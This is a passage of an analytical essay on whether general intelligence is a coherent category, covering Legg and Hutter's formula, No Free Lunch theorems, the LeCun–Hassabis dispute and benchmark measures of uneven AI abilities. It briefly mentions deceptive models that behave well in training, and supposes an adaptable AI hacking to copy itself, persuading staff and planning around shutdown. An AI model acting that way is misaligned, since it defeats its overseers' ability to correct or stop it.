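# Which AI alignment research agendas survive if general intelligence is not a coherent category

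## What does it mean to say that general intelligence is not a coherent category?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, even when the systems outperform the people overseeing them. Researchers follow different agendas, each with its own account of how AI could go wrong and its own method for preventing it. Some train models to follow written principles, others study a model's internal computations, and others look for ways for people to check work they could not do themselves. Many of these agendas took shape around the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a single system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.

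Some researchers deny that "general intelligence" names one real thing. If they are right, part of alignment research may address a machine that will never exist in the form researchers expect. How much of it does depends on what they are denying, and the debate is muddled because people use the same slogan for at least four different claims.

### Four claims that people run together

The easiest claim to establish is that general intelligence has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this alongside very different definitions, including a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits, and a test in which a machine must enter an average American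 home and make a cup of coffee. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) considers only the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals often have, leaving out economic measures and motor skills. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

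More evidence may not settle whether a machine has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats intelligence as what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one that mixes description with praise, so that competent speakers go on disagreeing even when they have all the facts. In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it deserved that description. Using the phrase "human-level" instead does not help much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare a machine with them. These objections are to the terms, and they leave open what machines can do.

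A deeper claim is that no single capacity underlies intelligent behaviour. On this view, a mind or a model succeeds at different tasks by different means, and "intelligence" is a label for all of them together. The AI researcher François Chollet gave sceptics one reason to doubt that high test scores are evidence of a general capacity to reason. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and with enough training data a developer can train a model to have skill without that capacity.

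The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that human intelligence is itself specialised. If people are good only at the problems their brains evolved to handle, a machine that matched them would be specialised for those same problems.

The last claim is that existing machines can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how broad a system is from how good it is. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. A single broad system can also be uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer. The two benchmarks do not share a scale, so the size of the gap means little, but it is odd that the model scored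 higher on mathematics that hardly anyone could attempt than on computer use, which a great many people do for a living.

A small example shows that the four claims are largely independent. Suppose everyone agrees to call a machine generally intelligent if it passes ten school exams, which settles the definition. A machine made of ten unrelated programs, one for each exam, could pass them all, so it would have all ten abilities together without a single capacity behind them. Another machine might use one learning method for every subject but fail history because most of its training was in mathematics. Its abilities would be uneven even though they came from a single capacity. Human intelligence might be specialised in either case, because the exams might cover only the small fraction of possible problems that human brains handle well. If the examiners later disagreed about the pass mark,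 the definition would be in dispute again, but nothing inside either machine would change.

### A formula for general intelligence

Anyone who holds that general intelligence cannot even have a precise definition has to deal with a formula from 2007. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions that experts had given of human intelligence and distilled them into one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote the idea as an equation:

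$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game of chess or a maze, and it includes the goal because it hands out the rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
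- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it; a long random string has no such shortcut.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

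The environments need unequal weights because $E$ is infinite, and a finite total cannot be split equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The results match intuition in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among countless others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that weights every computable environment by its complexity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI, and no one can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because $K$ is not computable.

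Legg and Hutter's formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so a bundle of ten thousand separate programs could score well, and a high score would not be evidence of a single capacity. The formula also gives humans no special status. Legg and Hutter remarked that much of the brain serves the human senses and is "quite specialised", and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already come close to a human score. Human specialisation is therefore compatible with a coherent measure of generality.

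Which of two agents counts as more intelligent can depend on how a measure weights different environments. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at navigation, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If chess gets three quarters of the weight, A wins by 0.725 to 0.45. If navigation does, B wins by 0.55 to 0.375. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) generalizes this by defining a family of intelligence measures, one for every choice of non-negative weights. Legg and Hutter's measure, the best-known member, gives much more weight to simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance on the few at or below 100 decides nearly the whole score (*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, 2019).

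*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no agent, however capable, comes out ahead on every weighting. The weights depend on program length, which depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. One machine could put 99% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's opening move leads to zero reward for ever and any other opening leads to full reward for ever. AIXI would then score at most 0.01, and any agent that opens differently would score at least 0.99. A similar construction, which punishes every departure from a chosen policy, can make "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy by this measure. Agents also can't be ranked without weights by checking whether one does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. In the full set of environments, no agent passes this test against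 any other, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these reference machines unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. This defence is fair, but it needs an account of which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter report that the most serious attempt to find one failed. The formula still seems to me to refute the bare claim that general intelligence cannot be defined.

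This requires someone to decide which environments count and how much weight each gets. Everyday definitions of AGI differ in that choice. OpenAI's charter puts the weight on paid work, Hendrycks and colleagues put it on a battery of cognitive tests, and the coffee test puts all of it on making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two camps that disagree about whether such weighted sums measure anything real. Intelligence realists hold that one universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that it makes sense to rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that each can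 be understood only in its own setting, and that ranking across systems is impossible or meaningless.

Realists and pluralists interpret the desert ant differently. It finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, a method that would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist says that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. A pluralist answers that it is "the same problem" only in the scientist's description. Examples alone will not settle this, since each side can redescribe the other's. Pluralism also has a problem, as Oldenburg and colleagues concede, because if every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They present the two views as ends of a spectrum, and a researcher can believe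 in a universal process while testing systems one domain at a time.

Their boldest claim is that major alignment agendas presuppose realism. They name three cases:

- Scalable oversight, the search for methods by which people or weaker models can judge the work of stronger systems. It presupposes, they argue, that alignment carries over from weak systems to strong ones because both run the same underlying optimisation process.
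- Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to criticise and revise its answers by a written list of principles. On their reading it assumes that harmful behaviour comes from a single value system that training can shape.
- Worries about deceptive models, which behave well in training while pursuing some other aim. These rest, they say, on the idea that any sufficiently capable system will develop an internal optimisation process of its own.

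Oldenburg and colleagues give each of these only a sentence or two, and they infer the assumptions from researchers' methods without claiming that anyone has stated them. The people who designed a method may well have been realists, but the method can work for reasons unrelated to realism, so an agenda's survival depends on what its argument requires. For instance, having a weaker model check a stronger model's proof requires proofs to be easier to check than to find, but it doesn't require the two models to share a universal process.

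### Striking out the term

In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers describes a "method of elimination" for testing whether a dispute is only about words. The parties stop using the disputed term and see whether they can still state something they disagree about. Little remains of the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet once the word "planet" is barred. The parties to a murder case, however, can still disagree about who held the knife without using the word "murderer".

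The same method works on an alignment agenda. We replace "AGI" in its argument with the abilities the argument actually uses, then check whether the conclusion still follows. The replacement has to be specific enough to test. "Every skill it would take to seize power" is not, because it just renames AGI. The replacement will be one or more of four assumptions, listed here from strongest to weakest.

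| Assumption | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | A single capacity causes performance on all tasks | Success at different tasks through unrelated mechanisms |
| Abilities that rise together | Systems better at one task are usually better at others, whatever the cause | Systems that improve in one area and stand still in the rest |
| Breadth in one system | A single system is competent in many domains | Strong systems that each cover only one domain |
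| Particular skills | A system has certain named skills, such as planning or hacking, at a certain level | Failure on a good test of the named skill |

The sceptics' four claims affect these assumptions differently. Disagreement over definitions undermines none of them. If no single capacity underlies intelligent behaviour, the assumption of one underlying ability is false, but the machine with ten programs still has breadth. If AI systems improve at some abilities without improving at others, the assumption that abilities rise together is weakened, and only measurement can show by how much. Human specialisation mainly weakens arguments that use "human level" as a threshold, because it makes that threshold arbitrary. An argument that needs only particular skills can hold even if all four claims are true.

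The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" is a good test of whether an argument needs the concept of general intelligence. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent still, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt this argument by replacing "intelligence" with skill at designing AI systems. The argument then needs two premises. The first is that people can build a system with more of this skill than they have, and the second is that every gain in the skill brings at least a proportionate gain in the next system. If each generation is 10% better than the last, design skill grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The second premise could easily be false. Chalmers considers gains that shrink from 10%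 to 5% to 2.5%, and on that pattern the skill levels off about a fifth above where it began. A sceptic who rejects the premise because of diminishing returns doesn't need to take a position on whether general intelligence exists.

Good's conclusion was wider than that, though. He had in mind a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities, and runaway skill at designing AI does not by itself bring skill in science, persuasion or war. His argument therefore also needs those abilities to rise with design skill. Chalmers argues that they need to rise together only within some type of system that people could build, and that it is enough if better designers can create other systems that have the further abilities. He suspected that enough abilities would correlate to make an explosion interesting, but called the extent of the correlation an open question. So the narrow version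 of Good's argument needs a particular skill and steady returns, and the wide version also needs abilities that rise together, but neither needs a single underlying ability.

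## Why do some researchers deny that general intelligence exists, and what is the reply?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disagreed over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had said on a podcast that there was "no such thing" and that people's sense of being general was "simply an illusion". Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

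### Human blind spots

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-authored, sets out his side at length. It argues that evolution gave people the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, such as moving around, seeing and planning. Outside that range, people perform badly or not at all, but they don't notice because they judge what counts as a wide range of abilities by their own. The paper concludes that human intelligence is specialised, so a definition of AGI modelled on it doesn't describe anything general.

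Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but programs that play far better are no longer hard to write. LeCun said on the podcast that people play worse than these programs because they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Carlsen to dispute the idea that human intelligence is general because people can train for any speciality, since he has trained about as well as a person can and still loses to cheap software.

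Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but his point was about what the system could learn in principle. He holds that brains and large AI models approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have unlimited time, memory or attention. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

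The appeal to Turing machines is weak on its own, since a laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and learns nothing until somebody writes the software. But the answer to that appeal relies on a test of generality that nothing could pass, because every finite system handles only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Such a test would not distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Carlsen's defeats also concern skill at one task, not breadth. Hassabis made a better argument in the same exchange when he pointed out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

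### No Free Lunch

The sceptics also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, which Wolpert first published in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that they establish that all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun concludes that there "can never be a completely general intelligence", because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

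Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example of how the theorem works. A learner has to predict an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number from 0 to 18. It sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0. But the three observations fit this function equally well:

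$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

"Mod 19" means the remainder after division by 19, and at 0 this function gives 9. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit the observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer at 0. If all of them are equally likely, no method can have a better than one in nineteen chance of guessing correctly. In general, with $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ observations, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. Each answer at an unseen input belongs to $k^{n-m-1}$ of them, so under the same assumption every method is right with probability $1/k$.

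The obvious reply is that some problems arise more often than others. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which the theorem holds for a set of equally likely search problems, in which a method looks for the best point in an unknown landscape. For each landscape in the set, the set must also contain every landscape made by shuffling its heights among its locations. Nearly every shuffled version of a mountain range is noise, with no slopes to follow. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

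Learning problems also have structure in common. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes using trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in a range of datasets, most of which compressed far below the size that random answers would need. Goldblum and colleagues then rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, as images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure, and the researchers could prove limits on the error for new cases. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and even untrained language models favoured simple sequences. If the world mostly produces simple patterns and one kind of network favours simple patterns,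 that network can do well in many fields.

Wolpert answers the first half of this reply by pointing out that he never claimed all problems are equally likely. He uses the uniform average only as a tool for comparing methods, and knowing that the real distribution is uneven does not tell anyone which method suits it. His example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tries several methods on data held back from training and picks the one that does best. Over all possible problems, a scientist who picked the one that does worst would win just as often. Everybody uses cross-validation anyway, so everybody relies on some assumption about the world, which Wolpert says nobody has managed to write down.

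Past success can't supply the assumption either, as Ebtekar and colleagues show, because choosing a learning method from experience is itself a learning problem and the theorem applies to it too. They conclude that every learner needs a starting bias that doesn't come from data. Their candidate is Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments. If $w_i$ is the weight of program $i$, then

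$$L_{\text{mix}} - L_i \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

where $L$ is total loss, the sum of $\log_2(1/p)$ over all predictions, with $p$ the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A specialised program that takes 100 bits to write down has a weight of about $2^{-100}$. The mixture's total loss can then exceed the specialist's by about 100 bits at most, however much data arrives. So there is a sense in which a generalist can compete with every specialist at once, at a bounded price.

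The generalist's disadvantage can be large when the specialist's program contains a lot of background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the generalist the same background knowledge, and prove that a rival can then do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the evidence they cite that leading AI systems roughly approximate it is preliminary. Still, the theorem cited against general intelligence doesn't require a separate learner for every field. It rules out a machine that learns everything mathematically possible, but an AI doesn't need to be one to run a company or hack a bank.

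Goldfeder and colleagues list Legg and Hutter's measure among the infeasible definitions, on the grounds that no finite system could do well in all computable environments. This objection seems mistaken, because the measure gives nearly all its weight to simple environments.

*The Relativity of AGI* defends a more careful version of the denial. Its definition of AGI leaves four things unspecified: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. Until someone specifies them, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false. The paper also argues that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. How serious this is depends on what "small" means. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an examiner replaces 1% of the tasks, the average can fall by at most 0.01, so the system fails only if it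 was already near the pass mark. If the examiner instead rewords every task slightly, the average could fall sharply, and in that case the original score was a poor guide to the system's breadth.

### Specialists on a fixed budget

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument for specialisation. Resources are finite, so a system that divides them among many tasks has less for each. Training on several tasks at once can also cause negative transfer, where the tasks compete for capacity in the model or push its parameters in conflicting directions. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which was accurate because its design and training were aimed at that one problem. They doubt that an AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

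The argument doesn't establish how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks all depend on some shared groundwork, such as reading and planning, which takes 80 units of computing to learn. A generalist with 100 units can learn the groundwork once and spend 2 units on each task. A specialist with 100 units has 20 left for its single task after learning the groundwork, so it does better on that task. But if the same 100 units are divided among ten specialists, each gets 10, which is too little to learn the groundwork. The specialist's advantage therefore depends on giving it all the computing. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so the question is how much structure real tasks share.

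The history of machine learning suggests that they share a lot. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks replaced methods designed by hand for particular fields, and how a single type of network, the transformer, then took over tasks in vision, language and other areas. This is better evidence for a common design than for a common system, since engineers can train one transformer on proteins and another on French. Large language models are stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has broad abilities and still achieved a near-perfect score in research-level mathematics.

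A model trained only on mathematics with the same budget might have scored even higher, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't report an experiment that compares the two. Proteins are still a good example for their side. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well on proteins are "really specialized", though he hopes for more generic ones.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what counts as one system. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and they take this as a concession to specialisation. They may be right, but such a model is still a single system with breadth, like the machine made of ten exam programs.

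### AGI as a research goal

General intelligence might exist and still be a bad goal for AI research. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is that a shared word gives a false impression of consensus. Another is bad science, because an experiment cannot refute a claim about AGI if nobody has specified what would count as failure. A third is that a goal can become popular through money or luck, without any good argument for it, and they suspect this happened with definitions based on economic value. They also object to treating AGI as a purely technical matter, because choosing which abilities are valuable involves social and ethical judgements. Finally, they object to leaving whole communities out of that choice.

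Of the traps Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, the one that matters most for safety is generality debt, in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They cite an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and that a system advertised as able to act in any environment has no such conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather researchers pursued many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

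The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has criticised researchers for treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Building a machine that wins at chess may bring its designers no closer to building one that can clear a table. This objection was strong against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, but it is weaker against a language model that already does many kinds of work. Such a model could still improve at some kinds of work and stall at others.

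All of this is mostly good advice about what researchers should pursue, but it is little help in predicting what they will build. A laboratory with a muddled goal can still produce a system with dangerous abilities, just as the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus, which is highly flammable, while looking for the philosopher's stone. Perhaps this happens more easily if the laboratory has put off deciding what the system is for.

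### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks defended the category in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that their standard requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, human-like thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person would pass if it did.

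They then sort the evidence for general intelligence in machines into three tiers and compare it with the evidence people accept for each other. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They argue that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on less evidence than this.

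This does not answer LeCun, because it starts from the premise he rejects. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran picked out the passage where Chen and his co-authors assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. At most, they establish that models have general intelligence if people do. A sceptic can accept that and conclude that neither has it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply, argues roughly along these lines. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

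Other critics accept that general intelligence exists but deny that machines have it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add empirical evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. When language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts using different criteria. Where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident ratings. The paper also plays down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems. That judgement is now out of date because AI has since settled some of the most famous problems in the field. Hassabis, who had defended the concept of general intelligence against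 LeCun a month earlier, also said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Maudlin's objection matters less for most safety questions than it does in philosophy. A look-up table that returned working instructions for breaking into a power grid would be dangerous even if it had no intelligence. The differences in method that Quattrociocchi and colleagues found matter more, because a model that gives the same answers as people on familiar cases, but for different reasons, may give different answers on new ones.

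Chen and his co-authors also hold that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A system could therefore count as AGI in their sense without having aims of its own, so someone can accept that AGI has arrived without believing that it will pursue goals.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't have to be good at everything from the start. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills.

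SAI has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they consider speed of learning easier to assess than a list of skills. But deciding which of two systems adapts faster overall requires a list of tasks and a weight for each, just as definitions of AGI do. SAI also covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define.

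The concept of SAI also includes most of the abilities that worry people about advanced AI. Humans can hack, persuade and plan, so an SAI could by definition learn to do each of these better than any human. It could then break into other computers to copy itself, persuade staff to help it and plan around attempts to shut it down. In one way SAI is harder to guard against than a system with fixed abilities, because it could learn to hack within days of a test that found no hacking skill.

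It is less clear whether a single system would have all these skills. Goldfeder and colleagues expect adaptation to need a variety of models, and they favour specialists whose coordination is "engineered rather than assumed". A developer could use an SAI to produce one system for network security and another for sales, and keeping them apart would be a real safeguard against a single system that combines the two. But the definition of SAI doesn't require this separation, and a customer who wants one assistant for everything has a reason to pay for the combination.

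LeCun conceded to Manyika that there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term artificial super intelligence, and said "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". His confidence that people will stay in charge of machines must therefore rest on something other than limits on their ability. In the interview with Manyika, he expects people to direct AI systems much as a professor directs a research team, even when the systems are smarter. On the podcast, he said that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". This claim about what machines will want could be true or false of an SAI just as easily as of an AGI.

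## What do measurements of AI abilities show?

Researchers now have test scores for thousands of AI models. These scores help answer two questions that are easy to confuse: whether AI systems' abilities are more uneven than people's, and whether models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The answer to both can be yes. Suppose three models take a maths test and a vision test, and we record how many standard deviations each one scores above or below the human average.

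| Model | Maths | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0 | −2 |
| Middle | 1 | −1 |
| Newest | 2 | 0 |

Each model is two standard deviations better at maths than at vision, which would be unusual in a person. But the models rank in the same order on both tests, and their scores on the two are perfectly correlated. Unevenness is measured here by comparing models with people, and correlation by comparing models with each other, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

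### How uneven are AI systems?

We can't directly compare GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and computer use, because the two benchmarks don't share a scale. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to give such scores one. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare each score with human scores on the same test:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

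- $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$.
- $\mu_i$ is the average human score on that task.
- $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the human scores.

They count any $z$ above 3 as 3 and any $z$ below −3 as −3, so that one wildly superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the resulting $z$-scores over all $N$ tasks, where $\bar z$ is their mean:

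$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

A model has a $J$ of 0 if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. People are also better at some tasks than others, but the human average on each task already reflects that, so a model with the typical human pattern of strengths counts as smooth.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. On AIME 2025, a 15-question contest for strong school mathematicians, the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the human average is 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

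| Model | AIME 2025 | $z$ | ARC-AGI-1 | $z$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between the two $z$-scores. Gemini 3 Pro is better than its predecessor at both tasks. It is also smoother, because its visual reasoning improved more than its maths.

Morris and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the method and leave the measurement of real models to future work. The figures also show how much the index depends on the choice of tests. A perfect AIME score gives a $z$ of only 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so a model that never made a mistake would still have a $J$ of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve in maths, which made a fall in $J$ likely whatever happened to its abilities in general.

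$J$ also depends on which people set the baseline. The maths baseline comes from experts, but the visual one does not. If average adults were the baseline for both, the maths $z$-scores might well reach the limit of 3, and $J$ would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one. The list of tasks is also a choice. Morris and colleagues suggest basing it on cognitive abilities, practical skills or the tasks people use AI for, and note that one European catalogue of skills has about 14,000 entries. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, someone has to decide what to include and how much it should count. Morris and colleagues hope that sharp changes in $J$ will give early warning of safety problems, but changing the list could also change $J$ sharply.

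*A Definition of AGI*, an earlier attempt at such a profile, took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on human tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
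| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models have made these totals out of date, but the profile is still instructive. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, and the total had risen 30 points in two years with no gain in long-term memory or speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the scores up because strength in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero. That seems too low if a developer can give the model a searchable notebook, and about right if the job requires it to learn from experience over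 months. How to combine the scores depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in the work at hand.

A person and a model with equal scores on a test can still find different things difficult. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models and eleven people a task that psychologists use to test working memory, in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. The people had difficulty remembering their earlier moves, scoring 0.90 out of 1 when they had to rely on memory and 0.98 when they could see a record. The models always had the full record but had difficulty using the information they were given. Several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text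 description to the image, although the text contained no new information about the state of the game.

### One scale or four?

Comparing models with people across dozens of benchmarks is harder, because few models have taken the same tests. The research group Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its core is one equation:

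$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$.
- $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It uses one number for each model's capability, and predicts a score of 50% when that number equals the benchmark's difficulty. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of reading comprehension, at 0 and its slope (how steeply scores rise with capability) at 1. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. They accept that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity.

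A single number fails more obviously when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can put people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science. An August 2026 extension of the index therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The extension predicts scores held back from the analysis much better than a single scale does.

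| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models in August 2026 |
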